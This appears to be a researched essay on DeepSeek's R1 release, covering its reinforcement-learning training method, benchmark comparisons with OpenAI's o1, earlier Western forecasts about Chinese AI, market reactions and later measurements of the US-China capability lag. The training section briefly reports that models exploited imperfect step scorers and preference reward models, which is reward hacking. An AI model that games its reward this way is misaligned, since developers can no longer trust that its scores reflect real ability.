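# The DeepSeek R1 release of January 2025 as a test of Western assumptions about Chinese AI

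## What DeepSeek released in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering a question. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as o1, the best model of this kind that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sold at the time. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free and published an account of how it had made the model. Many Western writers on the future of AI had assumed that US export controls, which since October 2022 have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, kept the country well behind. They also assumed that Chinese laboratories copied more than they invented, worked in secret and were directed by the state. R1 was a chance to check these assumptions against a model that people outside China could examine.

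DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm and already ran large AI systems. The policy researcher Ball (2025) writes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that AI researchers had thought well of DeepSeek's papers and models for at least a year before R1.

### The sequence of releases

OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024 but gave no technical details. Two months later DeepSeek had a preview on the web, as the news site Verdict noted when R1 came out. It was free, with a limit of 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that DeepSeek's preview did about as well as the preview version of o1 on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. Unlike o1, it displayed its reasoning steps.

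DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it uploaded without documentation on 25 December 2024. The programmer Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called that release mysterious. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 the next day with a technical paper. On 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as a model with "performance on par with OpenAI-o1". The company also sold access to R1 on its own servers, at a price that Ball put at one twenty-seventh of o1's.

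Investors took a week to react. By 26 January the DeepSeek app had topped Apple's App Store download chart, and on Monday 27 January US technology shares fell, with the chipmaker Nvidia down 17%. DeepSeek kept updating both models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists a new V3 in March and a new R1 in May.

### Models, weights and chips

A language model takes in text and computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. It writes by adding one token at a time. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, or parameters, and V3 has 671 billion of them. In pre-training, the developer runs text through the model, 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's case, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A pre-trained model has learned a lot about language, mathematics and code, but it only continues text and needs further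 training to become a model that answers questions.

Specialised chips do the arithmetic for each adjustment. A developer's compute is the amount of this arithmetic it can do, and its chips set the limit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens of pre-training. DeepSeek ran 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market, so a trillion tokens took 3.7 days and the whole of pre-training took a little under two months. With a quarter of the chips, it would have taken more than seven months. A run ten times as large on the same cluster would have taken a year and a half, by which time competitors would have moved ahead.

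Efficient design gets more training out of the same chips. V3 is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the network is divided into 256 sub-networks per layer. A small router picks eight of them for each token, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used at a time. For any given design, though, more chips still allow more training.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of text to imitate. The model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Writing these steps takes compute whenever someone uses the model, in addition to the compute used in training. On one set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens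 of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. OpenAI keeps o1's weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. DeepSeek put R1's weights on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, where people had downloaded them 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 came under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell what it covers. V3's first licence was narrower and ruled out military use, as the technology site The Decoder reported. With R1, DeepSeek also expressly allowed others to train their own models on its outputs. It did not publish the training data,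 so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) argue in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that without that data R1 is not truly open source.

### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek's researchers described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper they posted with the model and later revised. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), which describes the same training steps.

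DeepSeek's researchers began with V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained, and went straight to reinforcement learning. They skipped the usual step of first training the model to imitate worked solutions because they suspected that human examples would keep it from finding better ways to solve problems. This first experiment produced R1-Zero.

The training problems all had answers that a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran what the model had written against a set of tests. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, and another for putting its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. The researchers had also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but this was hard because it is unclear what counts as a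 step, and models learn to exploit an imperfect scorer (reward hacking). They also tried a tree search like the one used by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but it failed because a text can continue in too many ways.

To turn rewards into changes of the weights, they used a rule from their own earlier work, group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and the rule compares each answer with the rest of the group:

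advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives four answers and two are correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. Training then makes every token of the correct answers somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less probable. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and that of the others about −0.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves only some of the time.

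The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The group average makes this second model unnecessary, which matters to a company short of chips. In the real run, each of the 10,400 training steps covered 32 questions, with a group of 16 answers to each question. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps.

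During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, which Mercer and colleagues quote, gave the final score as 71.0%.) Its answers grew longer, though no one had asked for length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent as the model began to recheck its own work. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early steps and became common only after step 8,000.

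It is less clear how far this depends on the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain, and it recommends starting with a large model. Yet on 25 January, five days after the release, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported success with a version of DeepSeek's method. Reinforcement learning on just 8,000 problems had doubled the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model, from 16.7% to 33.3%. The group started with a model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which may explain the difference.

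R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and it was poor at following instructions and at ordinary writing. R1 is the result of four further rounds of training that kept the reasoning and repaired the rest:

1. The researchers collected a few thousand starting examples. They took R1-Zero's own solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. They trained V3-Base on these. Instruction-following improved a great deal, but the AIME score dropped to 59.0%.
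2. A round of reinforcement learning on checkable problems followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.
3. The model from round 2 then produced many solutions, of which the researchers kept the correct ones, about 600,000. They added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and the like, and trained V3-Base afresh on the whole set.
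4. In a last round of reinforcement learning, checkable problems came together with general requests, for which separate models trained on preference and safety judgements supplied the score. The researchers used those scoring models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

The last round of training barely improved the mathematics score, which ended at 79.8%. It mainly improved general usefulness, raising the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the quality of replies, from 62.1% to 87.6%. All the work on top of V3, including R1-Zero, added only about 5% to the chip-hours used to train V3.

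DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It took existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them on the 800,000 examples from round 3, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps, that model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6%.

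### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for strong high-school students, and every answer is a whole number. MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems from easy to hard. Both models solve nearly all of them, so it is of little use for comparing the two. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which human experts with web access did better than R1. Codeforces runs online programming contests and gives competitors a rating similar to a chess rating. R1's rating was higher than that of 96.3% of human competitors.

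The results are close, and the smallest gaps mean little. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's own figures, and the two companies may have tested slightly differently. The 0.6-point gap on the AIME is a fraction of one problem. R1 may also have seen the questions in training, because V3's training text runs to July 2024, months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with the test questions but concedes that its filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner comparison because it came after the training text was collected, and o1 did slightly better on it, solving 12.0 of 15 problems to R1's 11.3.

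R1 was weaker outside contest problems. It answered 30.1% of the short factual questions on SimpleQA, compared with 47.0% for o1, and trailed o1 by eight points on Aider, which tests code editing in several languages. The two models were level on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults. The description "on par with o1" was fair for mathematics and competitive programming but overstated R1's general knowledge.

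Ball calls R1 the first model to publicly match o1, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Moonshot AI, another Chinese firm, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME.

R1 roughly matched o1, an American model already on sale, but this did not put DeepSeek at the frontier, if that word means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, and shown results far better than o1's, though the public could not yet use o3. On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model of the new generation.

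## What Western scenarios and forecasts assumed about Chinese AI before January 2025

Before R1, Western writers on Chinese AI mostly fell into two camps. One expected a race against a secretive state that would steal technology it could not invent. The other thought China was years behind or not racing at all. Few people in either camp expected a private company in Hangzhou to give away a model about as good as the best one OpenAI was selling.

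### A race against a secretive state

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. According to a summary by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of human cognitive work, as early as 2027. He believed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would then give a decisive military advantage to whichever country had it first.

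The length of the American lead was therefore central to his argument. He thought the US could slow down at dangerous moments and check that its systems were safe if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months.

In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner rated Chinese language models "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs" and said they were often "mere ripoffs" of American open releases. His example was Yi-34B, which seemed to have the same design as Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. He came closest to measuring a lag in a footnote, where he wrote that another Chinese model, Yi-Large, seemed to have reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release.

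He did not expect chips to hold China back. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and he thought this was good enough. Huawei's best AI chip at the time gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. But chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, so more expensive chips would raise the total by much less. He thought electricity would be the real limit on the largest training runs, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the US has in total.

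In his account, the American advantage lay in algorithms. He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. A laboratory that kept two years of this progress to itself would do as well as a rival with ten times its compute, and one that kept four years would match a rival with 100 times its compute. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimated that American secrets were worth 10 to 100 times the compute. Export controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories.

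But Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was dismal, and he predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought stealing algorithms was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

He also expected that open source would "have a much harder time competing." In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that new entrants had been able to keep up because researchers published their methods, but that the leading laboratories were now keeping them private.

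Aschenbrenner listed reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data among the secrets to guard, and guessed that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Seven and a half months later, DeepSeek published a working method for doing this. He was right about the technique but had assumed that anyone who mastered it would keep it secret. R1 is weaker evidence against his prediction of theft, because a company can publish a method whether or not it was stolen.

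The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made racing to AGI its first recommendation, calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program". All 12 commissioners approved the report, which was sent to Congress on 19 November 2024. Under the proposal, the government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the defence department would give the project's supplies its top priority rating.

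The commissioners described China's approach to innovation as "state-centric", with ever tighter control from the top. They wrote of "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models, a phrase that leaves little room for a company acting on its own. They were more careful about capabilities. They judged the US ahead in models, advanced chips and total compute, but did not say how long the lead was, and they conceded that China had shown some ability to innovate around export controls.

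The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the recommendation the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, on his newsletter Obsolete. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages urging the US to race. He also looked at China's 2017 national AI plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the industry by 2030, about $190 billion by his estimate. The target looked to him like ordinary industrial policy, since a commercial forecast had put the Chinese market at $155 billion that year.

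Lovely argued that the commission had not shown that China was racing, but did not claim that China wasn't. Some critics feared that talk of a race would itself start one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, had argued in August that an us-versus-them framing gave China a reason to join a race.

### A country years behind, or not in the race

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the best-known source for the view that the US led China in AI by years. As chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, he had wanted the US to stay "two semiconductor generations ahead" of China, as Borak reported in the South China Morning Post. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later account by the news site Transformer, counts Schmidt and the think tanks RAND and CSET among those who shaped the thinking of the Biden administration,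 which treated chips as the chokepoint for slowing China.

In May 2024 Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He cited China's shortage of chips and the sanctions as reasons.

By November 2024, Schmidt had changed his mind. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports on a talk he gave at Harvard on the 18th, two months before R1. He said that he and other experts had known software would leak but had expected hardware limits to hold China back, which they did for a time. He added that China now seemed to have assembled enough chips, and that it also had more electricity and heavier state subsidies. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admitted that he had been wrong to think China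 was two to two and a half years behind. He named Alibaba's Qwen as one of the models that had persuaded him.

Schmidt was therefore among those who predicted strong Chinese models, but he overestimated their progress. Within six months he went from saying the US led by years to saying it was behind, yet even R1 only matched a model that OpenAI was about to replace.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote in a comment on Lovely's article, "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposted the comment almost in full. Gwern argued that no one in China would risk a billion dollars on a single training run without clear backing from the top leadership, which cared more about other things, such as chips and Taiwan. Gwern expected China to be a fast follower, reproducing new capabilities soon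 after others had shown they were possible. It would let the Americans pay for the discovery, then produce the result more cheaply. If the US reached AGI first, Gwern expected China to follow a year or two later at most, and asked what the US would do with that year.

Gwern had drawn these points from a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just been to Beijing. A commenter under Larks's post quoted the transcript to argue that Hsu had meant something else. Hsu had described "quiet confidence" among Chinese investors and technologists that the country would not fall far behind, and had mentioned national plans for data centres and chips. He then clarified that government and industry in China were planning together to stay at the frontier. That was a good forecast of the models, though it isn't clear that the planning had much to do with R1, which came from a hedge fund offshoot.

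Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI*, from the same month, sets out what it calls an extreme bear case, "for the sake of argument". In this scenario, China might have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, but they are scattered in lots of a dozen or a thousand. Training a frontier model requires a single owner with one large, well-connected cluster that it can tie up for three months or more. Companies without such a cluster would polish existing models, borrow from others and sell the results at almost no profit. Weak demand and the political risk of standing out would discourage more ambitious work. Chinese AI would therefore always be "just 6 months behind", and would mostly stay there even if the US dropped its sanctions.

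This text describes DeepSeek as a maker of cheap models that are good for "only some things". Yet the lag it assumes for China in the bear case is much shorter than the one Schmidt gave in May. A reader who took the bear case literally would not have been surprised by a Chinese model that matched o1 a few months after OpenAI first showed it.

Gwern also gave readers three questions for testing the forecast, and few other forecasters of 2024 made it so clear how they could be proved wrong. After six months, readers could ask where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from; after twelve, whether the world's best AI data centre was in China; and after eighteen, whether people were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better.

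### Four assumptions and their tests

These texts contain four assumptions that can be made exact enough to test. The wording below is stricter than any one writer's.

| Assumption | Exact form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Long lag | Because of export controls, Chinese developers reach each new capability level at least two years after a US model does. | Lags of less than a year, on several kinds of test and by more than one developer |
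| Imitation | Chinese developers reproduce American models and methods and originate few important ones. | A method that a Chinese developer published first and leading US developers then took up, or a capability that appeared first in China |
| Secrecy | Developers near the frontier, including Chinese ones, keep their weights and methods to themselves. | Chinese developers who repeatedly publish the weights and methods of their best current models |
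| State direction | The Chinese state sets the goals of the leading developers and supplies their main resources. | A leading developer that chose its own goals and paid for its own chips |

The long-lag assumption concerns both the length of the lag and its cause. Short lags would refute the assumed length but leave the cause open, since China might have had no lag at all without export controls. Testing the cause would require knowing whether Chinese developers gave up or delayed projects because they lacked chips, and whether the lag grew as the rules tightened and older chips wore out. The two-year threshold comes from the lower end of Schmidt's May 2024 estimate. A close score on a single test is weak evidence about the length of the lag, because both models may be near the top of a test that US models had mastered long before.

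A good imitator, such as Gwern's fast follower, would be expected to match an American model quickly, so a quick match is no evidence against imitation. The relevant evidence is how the developer achieved the match and whether others then copied its methods. Distillation makes this harder to judge, because a developer can invent a new training method and still train on another company's outputs.

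The assumption that Chinese laboratories would keep their work secret has the least support in the texts. Aschenbrenner predicted secrecy mainly for American laboratories, and Gwern assumed that Chinese companies would continue to release open models. But the idea of a race for a decisive weapon implies secrecy, since a state in such a race would be unlikely to let its best laboratory give its results away. One open release is limited evidence against the assumption, because a company that publishes this year's model may still withhold next year's.

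The two camps agreed about the importance of state direction more than they seemed to notice. The USCC thought that the Chinese state was driving AI development. Gwern thought that it was not, and that nobody in China would therefore make a really large bet. Neither view leaves much room for a company that gets close to the frontier on its own initiative. The assumption is also hard to test, because informal pressure on a company leaves few public traces, while almost any subsidy or meeting with an official can be taken as evidence of direction if nobody has set a threshold beforehand. Centralization, in which a state pools the country's chips and researchers into one project, would be much easier to see.

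### Why R1 is not a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group alone, so researchers can compare the two almost as if they had assigned the groups themselves. R1 can look like a natural experiment showing that US chip restrictions failed, because the US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 and a Chinese company matched o1 a little over two years later.

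People can agree on the facts about Chinese AI and still disagree about what the chip export controls did. In November 2024 Gwern argued that lifting them would not change the big picture, because the main obstacles were weak demand and fear of political trouble. Hsu said that people in China had told him the controls only helped Chinese companies, by forcing them to coordinate. Schmidt thought that the controls had worked for a while and then stopped. R1 doesn't settle the disagreement, because all three views depend on how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, which nobody could observe.

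American rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, in China until October 2023. R1 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips bought under the first, looser export controls. The stricter rules would affect developers only later, when they needed more chips than they had bought before the change.

Catching up was also easier when R1 came out, because reasoning models were new and the extra training that turned V3 into R1 took only a small fraction of the compute. Gwern had pointed out that one or two keen research groups can catch up with a model trained on 128 chips, whereas the leading model four years later might need a million chips and several nuclear power plants. The lag could therefore be short in the first months of a new technique and grow once the technique needs much more compute.

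One can still learn from R1, though more about some assumptions than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the assumption is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in early January 2025 an observer gives the long-lag assumption a 60% chance of being true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The observer puts the chance of a Chinese model roughly matching o1 that month at 2% if the assumption is true and 30% if it is false. Seeing such a model would then multiply the odds by 2/30, or 1/15, lowering them from 1.5 to 0.1 and the probability from 60% to about 9%.

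Suppose the same observer also sees a 60% chance that the state directs the leading developers. Either a state programme or a private company could produce a model like R1, but an offshoot of a hedge fund would be an odd choice for a state project. The observer therefore puts the chance of the release at 12% if the state directs the developers and 15% if it doesn't. (This pair of numbers implies the same overall chance of the release as the earlier pair, 13.2%, as it must if the observer is consistent.) The ratio of the two chances is now 0.8, so the odds of state direction fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and the probability falls only from 60% to 55%.

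The first result is too strong, however, because it treats R1 as a randomly chosen model, and people discuss R1 because it surprised them. Suppose that Chinese developers release 20 notable models in a year and the observer hears only about the most impressive one. If the long-lag assumption is true and each model has a 2% chance of appearing to match the best American model on sale, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If the assumption is false, the chance is almost 100%. The ratio is then about 1/3 instead of 1/15, and the observer should give the assumption a 33% probability instead of 9%. Treating the 20 releases as independent favors the assumption, since a real lag of two years would hold back all of them together. Looking at the whole series of Chinese releases, including the unremarkable ones, avoids the selection problem.

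### How surprised investors were

Share prices record expectations, and nobody can revise them afterwards, so the fall in technology shares on 27 January 2025 looks like a measure of how badly R1 upset people's assumptions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a Bank of Italy economist, compares it with the reaction to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 ranked third in the world on a broad index of model performance when it appeared.

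| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese) | n/a | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026. The companies that lost value in January 2025 were mostly chipmakers and other suppliers of compute, whereas the biggest losers in July 2026 were Moonshot's Chinese competitors.

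Taboga argues that R1 was mainly news about cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million to train V3, not counting earlier research, while a common estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Analysts later doubted how complete DeepSeek's figures were, but investors who believed them had reason to expect lower demand for chips. K3 cost $15 per million tokens, close to American prices, so it was news of one more competitor.

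If this is right, the 17% fall is a poor measure of surprise at Chinese ability. Investors who learned that China wasn't years behind, as they had thought, should have sold companies whose business depends on having the best model, but Meta's shares rose. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American developers with the most to lose, had no traded price at the time. By July 2026 traders on cryptocurrency exchanges could bet on their future share prices, and those contracts fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, but Taboga warns that such markets may be too thinly traded to be informative.

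The delay before the crash is also odd, because R1 was public on 20 January and American markets were open for four days before they fell. The cost figure for V3 was already a month old. Taboga notes that prices moved only after data on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. Investors were apparently reacting as much to the attention R1 was getting as to the model itself.

Even a price change caused by a single event depends on both how unlikely investors thought the event was and how much they thought it would matter. Suppose a share is worth 100 if no cheap Chinese rival appears (the numbers are again invented). An investor who sees a 10% chance of such a rival, and thinks it would reduce the share's value to 81.5, will pay 98.15 beforehand. When the rival appears, the price falls by 17%. Another investor, who sees a 50% chance but expects the value to drop to 71, will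 pay 85.5 beforehand. The fall is again 17%, although the rival's appearance surprises this investor much less.

Other news also moved prices on those days. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares fell more widely and the war between the US and Iran escalated again. Taboga did not try to separate these effects, and does not treat the falls as even an upper limit on what the models caused.

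Demand for chips did not fall after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper. The investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January because they expected cheap models to reduce demand for chips had drawn the wrong conclusion from R1.

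## How far Chinese models trailed American ones before and after R1

Under the long-lag assumption, a Chinese developer needs at least two years to reach a capability level that a US model has reached. Every measurement of the lag published since R1 is shorter than that, but the measurements differ widely. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's newest model was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen and about eight months behind on the US government's tests.

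### Lag and score gap

Lag is the time, in months, between the first US model to reach a capability level and the first Chinese model to reach it. A score gap is the difference between the best US and the best Chinese model on one test on one date, in points or per cent. If US scores rise steadily, one can turn the second into the first:

lag ≈ score gap ÷ yearly rise in the best US score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, combines many tests into one index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while the best score of models without reasoning has risen by 6 points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

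The lag and the score gap can even move in opposite directions. If US developers speed up and Chinese developers stay six months behind, the score gap grows while the lag stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A score gap that equaled a 14-month lag before then equaled a lag of only about seven months (14 ÷ 1.9) afterwards, so a shorter lag doesn't by itself mean that Chinese models have narrowed the score gap.

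### From GPT-4 to R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to beat it appeared 14 months later, in May 2024. That same month, Eric Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years.

R1's lag depends on which version of o1 it is measured against. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. But DeepSeek compared R1 with the finished o1 of 17 December, which was then 34 days old.

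R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, between o1-mini (136.6), a small model that OpenAI released with o1-preview, and the finished o1 (142.7). US models must have passed R1's level between those two releases, so R1 trailed them by 1.1 to 4.3 months. If US scores rose at a steady rate between the releases, the lag was 2.9 months.

By this index, R1 had not quite caught up with o1. DeepSeek's updated R1 came within a point of o1 in May 2025, 5.3 months after o1's release, and a model from Alibaba passed o1 in July, after 7.2 months. China's lag behind o1 was therefore one month when measured by a few mathematics tests and seven when measured by the whole index.

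All these counts start from public release, and a laboratory may have had its model for months by then. OpenAI showed results from o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release the full model until 16 April 2025. In a later table from Epoch AI, the earliest Chinese model to score above o3 is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. That is 9.4 months after o3's release, or 13.2 months after OpenAI showed its results, assuming the version shown was as good as the one released.

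In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) suspects that US companies hold their models back longer than Chinese ones do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and guesses that this makes the true lag about a month longer than release dates indicate. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected partners. Chinese laboratories also work with their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays affects the comparison.

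### How Epoch combines the tests

No single test covers the whole period. Tests that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for the models of 2026, and GPT-4 would have failed nearly every task in current tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

Each model gets one number, its capability. Each test gets two: a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise around that point. The expected result is

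expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 130 should score 12%. Epoch's software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores fit the observed ones as closely as possible. A model doesn't have to take every test, as long as the tests it did take overlap with those of other models. The scale has no natural zero, so gaps between models can be meaningfully compared in points but not in percentages. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

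Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model and finding how long ago the best US model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14 months. Every model that set a record on the index in those years was American. Since the lag was never less than four months, Epoch's count for R1 must have started in September 2024, not December.

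Epoch averages the lag over days, so it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. The best Chinese score stayed at about 145 from July to December 2025, so the lag grew by five months.

The index is probably the best single measure available, but its margins of error are large compared with the differences that matter here. R1's score could plausibly be anywhere from 136.9 to 141.2, a range that covers most of the gap between o1-mini and o1. The one-point rule also affects the measured lag. In Epoch's later table, DeepSeek's V3.2 of December 2025 is 0.8 points below o3, so under the rule it matched o3 eight weeks before Kimi K2.5 passed o3. Most of the underlying tests are also public, so a developer can train a model specifically to do well on them.

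### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual statistical report, put the score gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

A percentage of such a rating is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives a pair of ratings from July 2026 with a gap of about the same size. In Arena's ranking for building web pages, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 1,679 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,631. The difference is 48 points, or 2.9%. On a chess-style scale the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

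1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48/400)) = 57%

so voters should prefer Kimi K3 in four cases out of seven. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, this chance would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 2.9% to 1.8%.

Arena votes also measure what people like. That works for judging a web page, but most voters can't check a long proof or a security flaw. Chinese models could therefore trail by many months on harder work even when the gap on Arena is small.

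*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) reported a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford had reported a lower figure earlier in the year. The two figures come from different tests and dates, so they can't be treated as one series.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared R1, the May update of R1 and the newer V3.1 with four US models, including GPT-5, on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.

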